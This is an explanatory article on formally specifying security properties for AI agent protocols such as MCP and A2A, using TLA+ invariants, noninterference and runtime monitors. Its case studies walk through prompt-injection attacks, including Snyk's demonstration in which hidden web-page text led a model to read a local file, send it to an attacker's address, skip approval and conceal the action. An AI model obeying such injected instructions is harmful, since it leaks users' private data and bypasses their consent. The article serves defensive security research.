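# Formal security properties for AI agent communication protocols

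## Agent protocols, their participants and their attackers

An agent protocol is a published set of message types and rules that AI agents use to communicate with tools, data sources or other agents. An AI agent here means a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or sending a message, and other software carries them out. The best-known agent protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to connect agents with tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 to let agents hand work to one another. Both replace code that developers used to write separately for each pair of systems they connected. In July 2026, the project that maintains MCP reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This is not a count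 of users, because automated systems download the same library many times.

Researchers have started to ask what such protocols should guarantee, and to put the answers in a form that a computer can check. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, translated five protocols into mathematical models and searched them for sequences of steps that break a list of security requirements. Five of those requirements concern what agents do with content and rights:

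- Content integrity: untrusted content does not decide which privileged actions an agent takes, except where a stated rule allows it.
- Monotone delegation: rights can stay equal or shrink as agents pass them on, but never grow.
- Explicit consent: a sensitive action happens only after the entitled person has approved that action or a defined class containing it.
- Audit completeness: every action in a defined class has its own matching record in the log.
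- Safe composition: properties that hold for each protocol alone still hold when somebody connects the protocols.

### How agent protocols differ from web interfaces

Programs called each other over the web long before agents existed. For example, a weather service publishes the format of its requests and replies, and a programmer who uses it decides in advance what to do with the temperature it returns. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), a preliminary account of overlapping work, describes three ways agent protocols differ from this pattern.

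The replies contain natural language, which a model interprets. A tool's reply may be a page of prose, which is added to the model's context, the text from which the model works out its next step. That prose can contain instructions as well as facts. A program that reads a temperature from a numeric field will never treat the number as an order to delete a file, but a language model reading a page has no comparably firm way to separate the facts in it from the instructions.

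Agents also pass rights from one to the next. A right here means permission to perform one kind of action on one kind of object, possibly with limits. Much of the literature calls this a "capability", but MCP uses that word for the features a program supports. A user might let an assistant read a calendar, the assistant might give part of the job to a travel-booking agent, and that agent might call on a third. Someone must ensure that the third agent does only what the user allowed, even though the user may never have heard of it.

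Finally, developers combine the protocols. The output of an MCP tool becomes the text of an A2A task, and the agent that receives the task has its own tools. Cryptographers have long known that two protocols that are each secure alone can be insecure together. Zheng and Zhang argue that nobody had addressed this problem for agent protocols.

### The participants, and a running example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The assistant's host is the application that runs the language model, holds its context and sends its tool calls. The host is connected to two MCP servers, one that fetches web pages and one that reads files on the user's computer. It can also send tasks over A2A to a second agent, which another company runs.

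In a harmless run, the host requests a manifest from each server, which is the server's own list of its tools. The host then sends the model the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model requests a call to the fetching tool with the page's address. The host sends the call, the server downloads the page and returns its text, and the host adds that text to the context. The model then writes the summary. It never calls the file server's tools, although they are available to it throughout.

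In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host runs a separate client for each server, and each client connects only to that server. A server should not have access to the whole conversation or to the other servers. The connections are separate, but the host combines their contents in one context, where text from the fetching server can influence a call to the file server. The host is therefore a bridge, meaning software that carries content, rights or requests from one protocol connection to another. In this example it bridges two MCP connections, and it would bridge MCP and A2A if it sent the page's text to the second agent.

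A principal is a person, organisation or agent to whom one can attribute rights and actions. The user, the second agent and the company that runs that agent are all principals. Zheng and colleagues use the word only for the software parties, not for the people they serve. The broader sense is more useful for questions of consent, where it matters whether a person or a program gave approval.

### Five protocols and their versions

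MCP's current version is 2026-07-28, according to Model Context Protocol, which names versions by date. In this version, every request stands alone and carries its own version number and list of supported features, whereas earlier versions opened a session with a handshake and kept it alive across messages. If a tool needs the user's confirmation halfway through a call, the server replies with a request for input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer. In a roadmap last updated in November 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) targeted 30 March 2027 for the next release and listed agent identity and delegation as remaining work. The maintainers acknowledge there that MCP's authorisation assumes a person at a browser, while the caller is increasingly an agent whose user is absent, or one that starts other agents that should have narrower rights than their parent.

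A2A starts from an agent card, a manifest in which an agent describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends a task, which passes through states such as submitted, working and completed. The protocol does not cover what the receiving agent calls inside its own process, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, so the sender sees the result but not the steps that produced it. The foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, took on A2A as a project in August 2026. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) dates the first stable specification, version 1.0, to March 2026 and lists signed agent cards among its additions.

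Version 1.0 also lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation. The request travels back along the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the specification deliberately leaves open what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY has an interest in pointing out this gap because it develops identity software meant to fill it, but the omission matters a good deal for delegation and consent.

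The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) mainly deals with how agents that have no prior relationship identify each other. It gives each agent a decentralised identifier that other agents can verify cryptographically, and it also provides end-to-end encryption and rules for how long access tokens last. Zheng and colleagues found that it had the strongest built-in security mechanisms of the five protocols they examined. Zheng and Zhang expand the abbreviation as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and describe a white paper on multi-party negotiation, but the project's own name is "Agent Network Protocol".

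Two further protocols share the abbreviation ACP. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol covered communication between agents and the management of their life cycle. It merged into A2A in August 2025, so findings about it are now mainly of historical interest. The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors, including Zed and the JetBrains editors, with AI coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. It lets an agent read and write files through the editor. Agents may ask the user's permission before running a tool, but the protocol does not require it.

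The formal studies examined the protocols as they stood in early 2026, and the protocols have changed since. Zheng and colleagues tested software libraries at version 1.26.0 for MCP, 0.3.25 for A2A, 0.7.2 for ANP, 1.0.3 for the Agent Communication Protocol and 0.9.0 for the Agent Client Protocol. Their A2A library predates version 1.0, and their formal model of MCP follows the November 2025 specification, which still had sessions. Results about what happens when an MCP session closes do not carry over directly to the current protocol, which has none. Results about content that reaches the language model depend much less on the version, because the July 2026 MCP release changed how messages travel but not the tool output that the model reads.

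### The attacker

Protocol designers usually test their work against a hypothetical attacker that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. The Dolev-Yao attacker controls the network and can read, alter, replay or invent any message, but cannot decrypt a message or forge a signature without the key. If a protocol's security properties hold against this attacker, its users don't have to trust the network.

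Zheng and Zhang keep this attacker and add three powers specific to agents. Each of them can be placed in the running example.

- Instructions hidden in content, usually called prompt injection. The attacker writes text into the web page that the user wants summarised, and the model treats the text as something to carry out.
- Inflated manifests. A server declares tools or rights that it should not have, or describes a tool misleadingly, and the host relies on the declaration when it decides what the server may do.
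- Amplified delegation. The second agent receives the right to read one document and passes on to a third agent the right to read the whole folder.

Some attacks on AI agents don't require control of the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that the security firm Cyata found in Anthropic's own server for Git, the version-control system. To exploit them, an attacker only had to influence something the assistant would read, such as a project's README file or the description in a bug report, and anyone who can comment on a public project has that much access.

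Encryption and authentication do little here because encryption only keeps outsiders from reading or changing a message in transit, and authentication only establishes who sent it. In the running example, the hostile page arrives over an encrypted connection from the site the user named, and the fetching server passes it on unchanged. Every cryptographic check succeeds even though the text contains the instruction.

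A signed manifest, such as a signed agent card, lets a reader confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it, which stops an outsider from forging one. The signature does not establish that the description is accurate or that the issuer ought to have the rights it claims, since a dishonest company can sign a false description.

For delegation, a signature on the third agent's request proves only that the request came from the third agent. The file server also has to check whether the second agent ever held the rights it passed on. A credential can carry that information if it lists the limits set at each hop, but the protection then comes from the limits and from a receiver that checks them, so a protocol has to define both. ANP verifies identities and encrypts messages throughout, but when Zheng and colleagues combined it with MCP and with A2A in their models, the verified identities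 did not limit what content could do or how far delegation could reach.

### A failure across two servers

*Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), by the security company Snyk, demonstrates an attack that closely follows the running example. The host was LibreChat, an open-source chat application, running OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini. It was connected to Anthropic's official web-fetching server and to a community-built server that converts web pages or local files into plain formatted text.

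The user asked the agent to fetch a page that the attacker controlled. The page contained a paragraph that browsers do not display but that entered the model's context. In it, the attacker instructed the model to convert a sensitive file on the local machine, attach the contents to a web address belonging to the attacker, and fetch that address. Fetching an address sends it to whoever runs the site, so the agent's tool for reading the web could also send data out. The attacker also instructed the model not to ask for approval and to conceal what it had done. The model complied, and the user saw no request for confirmation.

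The demonstration showed that the attack can work, but it used one older model and included no measured success rate, so it provides little evidence of how often such attacks succeed. The file-converting server also accepted any path, so it would read any file that its process could open. Its maintainers fixed this flaw in May 2025 after Snyk reported it. The fix limits which files are exposed, but an attacker can still use the same two calls to extract files that the server is allowed to read.

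The same pattern also worked against later models. The software developer Willison (2026) described an attack by Ayush Paul on Anthropic's Claude chat application, which has memories of a user's past conversations and a built-in tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had foreseen the danger and restricted which addresses the tool could visit, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had fetched. Paul built a page where the model's choice of links revealed private details, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Willison reports that Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. The attack did not involve MCP, but it combined the same elements as Snyk's: private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

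Zheng and colleagues read the Snyk case as the joint failure of four controls.

1. Nothing stopped the web page's text from steering later actions. A control on content would have let the model summarise the text without letting the text choose the next tool.
2. Nothing limited how the host combined rights from different servers. Reading a file and contacting a website may each be acceptable, while doing both in one piece of work lets the file escape.
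3. The user's consent had no clear boundary. A request to summarise a page counted, in effect, as permission to read a local file and transmit it.
4. The records gave no view of the whole. Each call looked valid by itself, and only the sequence, with the web page as its origin, revealed the harm.

A confirmation dialogue would not have been enough to supply the missing consent. In a separate demonstration, Snyk used hidden text in a source file to make a coding assistant append an extra command to a routine cloud service request. The editor asked the developer for approval, but the command it displayed began exactly as the developer would have expected.

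Snyk advises treating MCP servers as untrusted third-party code, testing them for familiar bugs and isolating them from the rest of the machine. Zheng and colleagues accept this advice but object that it covers servers one at a time. They believe no component was responsible for enforcing the rule that was broken, which is that content from the network must not authorise a file read followed by an outbound message. The fetching server is responsible for network access, the converting server for files, the host for the choice of tools, and the user interface perhaps for consent.

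That is somewhat too strong for MCP, whose architecture page makes the host responsible for security policy, consent and interactions between servers. However, the page does not define which content flows the host must block. In the November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025) acknowledged that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, and recommended that developers build consent and access controls into their applications. A developer could follow every message format correctly and still build the assistant that Snyk attacked.

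Snyk's case involved no delegation, so the running example includes a second agent. Suppose that the host doesn't summarise the page itself but sends its text to the second agent, along with permission to use the file server. The hidden instruction now reaches a model that the user did not choose, inside a process that A2A does not describe. If the second agent enlists a third, the file server may receive a properly signed request from a party that neither the user nor the host has dealt with. The server must then decide whether the user's original request to summarise one web page covers this new request.

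## From a security requirement to an invariant

When a file server receives a signed request from an unknown third agent, it can't tell whether the user's original request covers the new one until someone specifies what the server should compare. Formal methods begin by listing the facts that matter at one moment, called the state, and the steps that can change them. A security requirement then becomes a formula about those facts, and a program can search for a sequence of steps that makes the formula false. The simplest such formula is an invariant, a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach.

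### A state machine for the running example

A state gives a value to every variable of the model at one moment. Seven variables are enough to describe the assistant, its two servers and the agents it enlists.

| Variable | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `session[s]` | The status of session s: "new", "open", "error" or "closed" | The host's session with the file server is open |
| `cred[s]` | The status of the credential for session s: "none", "valid" or "revoked" | The host's access token for the file server is valid |
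| `rights[p]` | The set of rights that principal p holds | The assistant may read notes.txt |
| `grants` | All delegations so far, as triples ⟨p, q, r⟩ | The assistant passed the right to read notes.txt to the second agent |
| `context[p]` | The items in agent p's context, each with a label for its source | The page's text, with the label "web" |
| `approvals` | The actions that people have approved, as pairs ⟨u, a⟩ | The user approved fetching the page |
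| `log` | The log's records, in order | The host recorded the fetch |

A session here is any connection with a beginning and an end. The July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions, so a model of it would need to replace each reference to a session closing in the formulas below with some other event, such as the end of the user's task.

Seven actions move the model from one state to the next.

```
Open(s)            session[s] = "new" ∧ session'[s] = "open" ∧ cred'[s] = "valid"
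Call(p, s, r)      cred[s] = "valid" ∧ r ∈ rights[p] ∧ context'[p] = context[p] ∪ Reply(s, r)
Delegate(p, q, r)  rights'[q] = rights[q] ∪ {r} ∧ grants' = grants ∪ {⟨p, q, r⟩}
Approve(u, a)      approvals' = approvals ∪ {⟨u, a⟩}
Record(a)          log' = Append(log, a)
Close(s)           session[s] = "open" ∧ session'[s] = "closed"
Fail(s)            session[s] = "open" ∧ session'[s] = "error"
```

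The sign ∧ means "and", and a prime marks the value after the step. The parts without a prime are conditions that must hold before the step can happen. Any variable that a line omits keeps its value, although modellers must write that out in TLA+, the language this notation comes from. So p can use the right r over session s if s has a valid credential and p holds r. The reply then joins p's context with a label for its source.

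Each action has only the conditions that the protocols impose. Zheng and colleagues found that MCP recommends consent and logging but requires neither, so a call in this model needs no earlier approval or later record. They found no rule in A2A that limits what an agent may pass on, so `Delegate` has no condition. If the desired checks were built into the actions, every property would hold in the model whether or not the protocols enforced it.

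None of the variables represents the language model. `Call` can happen whenever its conditions hold, for any right that p has, which treats the language model's decision as a free choice. Zheng and colleagues similarly represent the effects of content and delegated rights but not the inner workings of a language model. A property that holds in such a formal model holds whatever the language model decides. If the property fails, the result shows that the failure is possible but not how often it would happen.

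### TLA+ and the TLC model checker

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed TLA+ for describing systems that change step by step. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, give the standard form of a specification, leaving aside for the moment anything that must eventually happen:

```
Spec ≜ Init ∧ □[Next]_vars
```

The sign ≜ means "is defined as". `Init` describes the initial state. In the running example, every session is new, every credential is "none", the assistant holds the rights that the user gave it, its context contains only the user's request, and the remaining variables are empty. `Next` is true of a step if the step is one of the seven actions, for some choice of sessions, principals and rights. The box □ means "always", and `vars` is the list of all variables. The whole formula describes a system that starts in a state satisfying `Init` and in which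 every step either satisfies `Next` or leaves all variables unchanged.

A stuttering step is one that changes none of a model's variables. If the second agent delegates something over A2A while the host's MCP sessions are idle, the MCP variables stay the same, so the MCP model allows the delegation as a stuttering step. A modeller can therefore combine the A2A and MCP models without rewriting either.

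TLC is the model checker for TLA+. The user first gives every set a fixed size, such as two sessions and three agents. TLC lists the starting states, applies every possible action to each of them, tests the invariant on every new state, and repeats this with those states until no new ones turn up. If it finds a state where the invariant is false, it stops and prints the trace that led there, which is the counterexample. The search moves outward one step at a time, so no shorter trace leads to a violation. Zheng and Zhang run TLC separately for each property, because a joint run would stop at the first violation without reporting the others.

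### Six supporting properties

Besides the five properties about content and rights, Zheng and Zhang list six that the five rely on. A limit on the second agent's rights, for example, is worthless if anyone can pose as the second agent. Zheng and Zhang describe all six in words and print a symbolic formula for one of them, the rule on credentials. In the notation above, the six become:

| Property | Formula, for every s, p, r and m |
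|---|---|
| Verifiable identity | `Call(p, s, r) ⇒ p ∈ verified` |
| Manifest bound to its author | `m ∈ accepted ⇒ Signed(m, m.author)` |
| Well-formed messages | `m ∈ received ⇒ m ∈ Message` |
| Complete session lifecycle | `session[s] ≠ "closed" ⇒ ENABLED Move(s)` |
| Restrictive behaviour on error | `session[s] = "error" ⇒ ¬Call(p, s, r)` |
| Credentials end with the session | `session[s] = "closed" ⇒ cred[s] = "revoked"` |

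The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". Three variables appear only here: `verified` holds the principals that have proved their identity, `accepted` the manifests that the host relies on, and `received` the messages that some party has acted on. `Message` is the set of all messages with the right fields and a known type of action. `Signed(m, q)` is true if m has a valid signature by q. `ENABLED Move(s)` is true in a state from which some step could change the status of session s.

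The small model already breaks two of these rules after a fault. If a session opens and then fails, it stays in "error" permanently, because `Close` works only on an open session. That violates the lifecycle rule, which Zheng and Zhang intend to cover suspension, resumption and recovery from errors. The credential is still valid, so the assistant can keep making calls over the failed session, which violates the rule on errors. MCP's closest requirement to this second rule is that a server must answer an unauthorised request with HTTP error code 401.

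Some formulas hold even when a user would object to what happened. For example, the owner of the file server might rewrite a tool's description a week after the user approved the tool, then sign the new version. The manifest is still bound to its author, so the formula remains true. An attacker can satisfy the rule on messages just as easily by putting instructions in an ordinary text field.

### A credential that outlives its session

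The rule on credentials fails without any attacker. In the running example, the shortest counterexample has two steps.

| Step | Session with the file server | Its credential |
|---|---|---|
| Start | new | none |
| `Open(files)` | open | valid |
| `Close(files)` | closed | valid |

After the second step, the session is closed but the credential is not revoked, so the implication is false. Zheng and colleagues found such a trace in their model of MCP's November 2025 specification. They label each action as part of the protocol, an event in the environment (such as a token expiring) or a move by an attacker, and this trace needed no move by an attacker. The specification did not require revocation and only recommended limits on a token's lifetime, so they classify the result as a recommendation gap, where developers may ignore the protocol's advice, rather than a breach of the specification.

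The surviving credential still works because `Call` checks the credential and the right but not the session. Someone who copied the token while the session was open can therefore keep reading files after the user believes the connection has ended.

Making `Close` revoke the credential in the same step would fix this, but real systems often can't do so because one machine ends the session while another keeps the list of valid tokens. If the model has a separate `Revoke` action that follows `Close`, TLC reports a violation in the state between the two, however soon revocation follows. Revoking the credential before closing the session avoids the problem.

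The formula is too strict in other ways. It rejects a token that expired before the session closed, because "expired" and "revoked" are different values. It also assumes that every session has its own credential. If two sessions share a token, closing one forces the system either to cut off the other or to break the rule.

Arguably the user needs something narrower, namely that nobody uses the credential once the session has closed:

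```
Call(p, s, r) ⇒ session[s] = "open"
```

An unused token may then remain without breaking the rule, but the server has to check at each call whether the session is still open. A server that keeps no record of sessions can't do that, and would have to rely on revocation or on tokens that expire quickly.

### Conditions on steps and on the past

The narrower rule is a condition on a step, since it restricts what may happen when a call takes place. The rules on identity and on errors are of the same type. Some conditions of this type have to compare the states on either side of the step. An example is that a closed session never reopens:

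```
□[session[s] = "closed" ⇒ session'[s] = "closed"]_vars
```

No single state can reveal a violation, because an open session is perfectly normal. The fault lies in the change from "closed" to "open".

Other requirements depend on events further in the past. Suppose the assistant may read a file only after the user has approved that read. It is not enough to require that every read in the log has a match in `approvals`. This formula is true even if the user clicks "allow" after the file has already left the machine, because a set of approvals does not record their order relative to the reads. It can also be false for a run that meets the requirement, if the host deletes an approval after using it.

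A history variable solves this. It is an extra variable that records what has happened and has no influence on what happens next. Call it `hist`, start it as an empty sequence, and have every action add its own name and arguments to the end. The requirement on file reading is now an invariant on states, because each state contains the whole past:

```
∀ j : IsRead(hist[j]) ⇒ ∃ i < j : hist[i] = Approve(user, hist[j])
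```

Every read at position j in the history must have been approved at some earlier position i. TLC can check this like any other invariant.

According to a theorem that Lamport and Merz state without proof, such an addition is harmless if the modeller adds a starting value for the new variable to `Init` and a new value for it to each action, and changes nothing else. The new value may depend on the other variables, but no other variable may depend on the history variable. The extended specification, with the history variable hidden, then allows exactly the same behaviours as the original.

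Their example is a server that receives numbers and replies whether each is the largest or smallest so far. One version of the server remembers every number, while another remembers only the two extremes. Nobody can recover the full list from the extremes, so nobody can show directly that the second version does everything the first requires. A history variable that collects the numbers supplies the missing information, and a real server doesn't have to store that variable.

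The difference between `hist` and `log` matters for auditing. Real software writes the log, and it can omit a record or write a false one. The history exists only in the model and is complete by construction, so a modeller can check the log against it. If an action's conditions referred to `hist`, some component of the real system would have to keep that history.

### What must never happen and what must eventually happen

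Conditions on states, steps and the past have something in common: whoever watches a run can point to the moment at which it broke the rule. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this idea exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run ends, and a property as a set of such runs. A property P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite opening part that no continuation can repair:

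```
σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃ i : ∀ β : (first i states of σ, then β) ∉ P
```

Once the assistant has read the file without approval, nothing that happens later undoes it. A liveness property is one that never becomes hopeless in this way. Every finite opening α has some continuation β that satisfies it:

```
∀ α : ∃ β : (α, then β) ∈ P
```

In the file server example, the owner rewrote a tool's description after the user had approved it. One might require re-consent, meaning that the user eventually approves or refuses the new description. No finite trace violates this requirement, because the user may still answer after the trace ends. Alpern and Schneider call this form "leads to", since an event of one kind must eventually follow an event of another.

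TLC can check such requirements, but only with an added assumption. The formula `Init ∧ □[Next]_vars` allows the system to stop permanently, so almost any requirement that something eventually happen fails. Modellers therefore add a fairness condition. Lamport and Merz write `WF_vars(Respond)` to require their server to reply to each number. WF stands for weak fairness, which means that an action that stays possible forever must eventually happen. This is reasonable for a server that its operator keeps running. The same condition on `Approve` would assume that every user answers every dialogue, and a passing check would depend on that assumption.

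A better requirement is usually that nobody calls the altered tool until the user has approved its new description. This is a safety property, and it protects even a user who never returns. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a requirement that combines the two can always be separated into them. Here a protocol can guarantee that the tool stays blocked until the user approves it, but whether that ever happens depends on the user.

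Safety properties alone make a poor specification, because an assistant that refuses every request breaks no rule about calls, delegation or consent. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 16 properties for a host agent and 14 for the tasks it hands out, including both safety and liveness properties. One safety property allows the host to invoke an outside agent or tool only after validating it, and one liveness property requires every invoked sub-task to eventually produce a result.

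They also show how easily a formula can be weaker than its description. One property is described as requiring that it always be possible to reach a state where the host replies to the user. Its formula, `EF(Resp)`, requires only that some path from the start leads to a reply. A host that could get permanently stuck after a bad tool call would still satisfy the formula if another path led to a reply, but it would not meet the description.

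Even the weaker formula is useful as a test of the model itself. If the conditions on the actions are so tight that no session can ever open, then every rule that begins "if the session is closed" is true only because its condition is never met. A modeller can guard against this by using TLC to check the claim that the user never receives a summary. A counterexample would show that the model does allow a summary to reach the user.

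### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements cannot be expressed as a set of acceptable runs. For example, the user might ask for a summary, and the assistant fetches the page and then reads notes.txt. It is impossible to tell from this run alone whether the page's text caused the assistant to read the file or whether it would have done so anyway. Finding out requires comparing this run with one in which the user made the same request but the page had different content.

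Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements "hyperproperties" in 2008. A property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all the system's runs is one of its members. Their examples are secure information flow and service-level agreements. A promise about mean response time, for instance, concerns all runs together, so one slow reply does not violate it. The classic security example is noninterference, which requires that one party's inputs make no difference to what another party observes.

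Removing some of a system's possible runs can't break a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty, such as one that restricts information flow. Suppose a host decides at random whether to read notes.txt, whatever the page contains. Its choice then reveals nothing about the page. If we remove the runs in which the page is harmless and the host reads the file, and those in which the page is hostile and the host doesn't, every remaining run was possible before. But the host now reads the file exactly when the page is hostile, so its choice depends on the page.

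TLC checks individual states, so it cannot directly compare two runs. Modellers can work around this with self-composition, which puts two copies of the system in one model. Both copies receive the same request but different pages, and an invariant on the combined state compares what they do. Schneider reports in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* that self-composition lets the existing TLA tools verify a class of hyperproperties that includes the security conditions he and his colleagues had encountered.

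Combining two copies of a system with a million states can produce a model with a trillion. In agent systems, the language model's decisions are also free choices, so the two copies can act differently even when they read identical pages. Comparing their actions directly can therefore produce violations that have nothing to do with the page. To avoid this, the modeller has to force the two copies to make matching choices, or compare the range of actions open to each copy instead of the action each one takes.

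### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A model checker examines a design in advance. A host can also monitor the assistant while it works and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of this method for monitors that have access only to the steps taken so far in the current run. Such a monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, so it can enforce only safety properties. Schneider adds that it can't enforce all of them.

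One of his examples, a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file, is very close to the running example. A monitor for this rule needs to store only whether a read has occurred. It allows everything before the first read and blocks every send afterwards. A host with this monitor would have stopped the attack on LibreChat at its last step, since fetching the attacker's address counts as sending. It would also stop a user from having the assistant read some notes and then look up a web page about them.

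Schneider explains why such overreach is common. Information flow policies are defined by comparing runs, so no monitor of this type can enforce one exactly. Monitors meant to prevent leaks instead enforce a stricter safety property, which rules out leaks but also some harmless runs.

Availability can be a liveness property or a safety property, depending on how it is defined. If it means that nobody waits forever for a service, it is a liveness property, and a monitor cannot enforce it. If it means that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds, it is a safety property, because a breach can be observed as soon as the time is up. Re-consent within 24 hours would be a safety property for the same reason. A host still couldn't make the user answer or stop time from passing, but it could disable the tool after 24 hours.

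Basin et al. (2012) address this difficulty by refining Schneider's account to separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They then work out which policies are enforceable under that division. In the running example, the host can block its own call to the file server, but it can't block, or even see, a call that the second agent makes inside another company's process. A rule about what the third agent may read can be a safety property even if the host can't enforce it. In that case, a component that handles the third agent's request, such as the file server, has to enforce the rule.

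### What a bounded check establishes

TLC tests every state within limits the modeller sets, which are small because the number of states grows very fast. In the running example, a session has four possible statuses and a credential has three, so two sessions and their credentials have 144 combinations. If four principals can each hold any selection of four rights, there are 65,536 ways to distribute them. Together these allow up to 9.4 million states before counting grants, contexts, approvals or the log. A fifth principal raises the figure to about 151 million. Not all of these states are reachable, but the growth is typical.

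Zheng and Zhang used two or three agents and two rights. Zheng and colleagues limited runs to 12 operations. Their MCP model included three sessions, three tools and eight messages, and their A2A model included four agents, three rights and eight messages. Every failed check in the single-protocol models finished within five minutes because TLC stops when it finds a counterexample.

A violation found within such limits also occurs in larger versions of the model, provided that the extra agents and sessions don't prevent the same steps. Zheng and colleagues argue that larger numbers would mostly add rearrangements of existing traces, and that known attacks need only a few components. The Snyk attack, for instance, used one tool on each of two servers. This is a good reason to trust the violations a check finds, but it gives much less support to a pass. Both papers warn that a pass within the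 limits proves nothing about larger systems. Suppose a file server remembers only the last 20 revoked tokens. A revoked token would start working again after 20 further revocations, and a model with three sessions would never show it.

A counterexample may also come from a mistake in the model. Zheng and colleagues therefore replay traces against the protocols' software libraries where they can, and classify false alarms caused by the modelling separately.

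Covering every size at once requires a proof. Alpern and Schneider note that proofs of safety properties rest on an invariance argument, which shows that the formula is true at the start and that no step can make it false. The rule on credentials can be proved this way if we assume that `Close` now revokes the credential in the same step that closes the session. At the start no session is closed, so the rule holds. `Open` applies only to a new session and leaves it open. `Close` preserves the rule by the assumption above, `Fail` moves the session to "error", and the remaining actions change neither variable. The rule therefore holds for any number of sessions and runs of any length.

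The proof holds only if the list of actions is complete. Many authorisation systems let a client renew a token that is about to expire. If a developer adds a `Renew` action that sets the credential to "valid" without checking the session, a client can close the session and then renew the token, and the rule is false again.

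## Content integrity

A rule about credentials refers to facts that software keeps anyway, such as whether a session is open. Content integrity refers to influence, which no ordinary variable records. The word "integrity" also covers two older guarantees, and a protocol can offer both without protecting anyone from prompt injection. The three claims are:

- Nobody altered the message in transit.
- The message came from its stated author.
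- The message's content did not gain control over privileged actions, such as reading a local file, sending data out or making a payment.

Suppose the website in the running example signs every page it serves, including the comments that visitors post. One visitor posts a comment telling AI assistants to read notes.txt and fetch an address that contains the file's text. The host verifies the signature and adds the page to the context, and the model then follows the comment's instructions.

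```
page received = page sent                  true
Signed(page, site)                         true
the page did not cause Read(notes.txt)     false
```

Anyone with the page and the site's public key can check the first two lines. The third line needs a definition of "cause".

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer supplied a suitable definition in 1982, in work on computers that many people share. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group can see. For a deterministic machine, take a sequence of commands w, delete every command that the first group gave, and compare what a member u of the second group sees in each case:

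```
output(u, w) = output(u, purge(w))
```

In the usual application, secrecy, the first group works with classified data and the second has no clearance. For integrity, the web page replaces the first group, and the host's privileged actions replace what the second group sees.

Deleting the page would leave nothing to summarise, so it makes more sense to replace its text. Let `Priv(q, t)` be the set of all sequences of privileged actions that the host could take after request q if the page contains text t. Content integrity without any exceptions is then:

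```
∀ q, t, t′ : Priv(q, t) = Priv(q, t′)
```

Two runs of the running example show a violation.

| | Harmless page | Hostile page |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Summarise this address | Summarise this address |
| Text that enters the context | A museum's opening hours | The same opening hours, plus an instruction to send out notes.txt |
| Privileged actions that follow | None | Read notes.txt, then fetch the attacker's address |
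| Reply to the user | A summary | A summary |

The two summaries may differ, because writing a summary is not a privileged action.

The state machine for the running example treats the language model's decision as a free choice, so every permitted call is possible whatever the page contains. If we compare sets of possible actions, the two sets are therefore always equal, and the formula holds even for the host that Snyk attacked. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem because the hostile page makes the file read far more likely. Alternatively, we can make the worst-case assumption that any text in the context can decide the next action. Most practical defences do something like this.

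Noninterference is a hyperproperty, because a single run is not enough to determine what caused the host to read notes.txt. A sound host might read that file before every summary, for example because the user keeps style preferences there.

Zheng and Zhang use a simpler requirement, which they call prompt integrity: external inputs such as tool outputs must not be able to modify system prompts or control directives. They state it in words only. One way to write it as an invariant is to add a variable `control` for the text that directs the model:

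```
∀ i ∈ control : i.source ∉ {"web", "tool", "agent"}
```

TLC can check this invariant on single states, a great advantage over noninterference. But the invariant concerns where text is stored, not what the text causes, so the result depends on what the modeller puts in `control`. If the variable holds only the system prompt (the host's standing instructions to the model), the Snyk attack satisfies the invariant because the hostile paragraph stayed in an ordinary tool output. If it holds the whole context, every summary of a web page is a violation. In the MCP counterexample that Zheng and colleagues report, a compromised tool response becomes part of the control state. This shows that nothing in the modelled protocol keeps such a response out of the control state, but not that any particular model would then act differently.

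### Following labels through a model call

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. In the paper's examples, a label is a set that can contain U for untrusted and S for secret, so the empty set {} means trusted and public. Anything computed from two values gets the union of their labels. A tool can reject arguments whose labels contain an element it does not allow.

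Applied to a host that keeps everything in one conversation, the rules work as follows.

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| The user's request enters the conversation | {} |
| The fetching server returns the page's text | {U} |
| The host adds that text to the conversation | {} ∪ {U} = {U} |
| The model replies with a call to read notes.txt | {U} |
| The file tool accepts only arguments without U | Refused |

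Trusted and untrusted text mix in the model call. Nobody can tell which words in a prompt produced which words in the reply, so the reply takes the label of the whole conversation. Labels therefore secure the property by blocking more than they need to. The file tool would refuse the same call even if the page were harmless and the model had ignored it.

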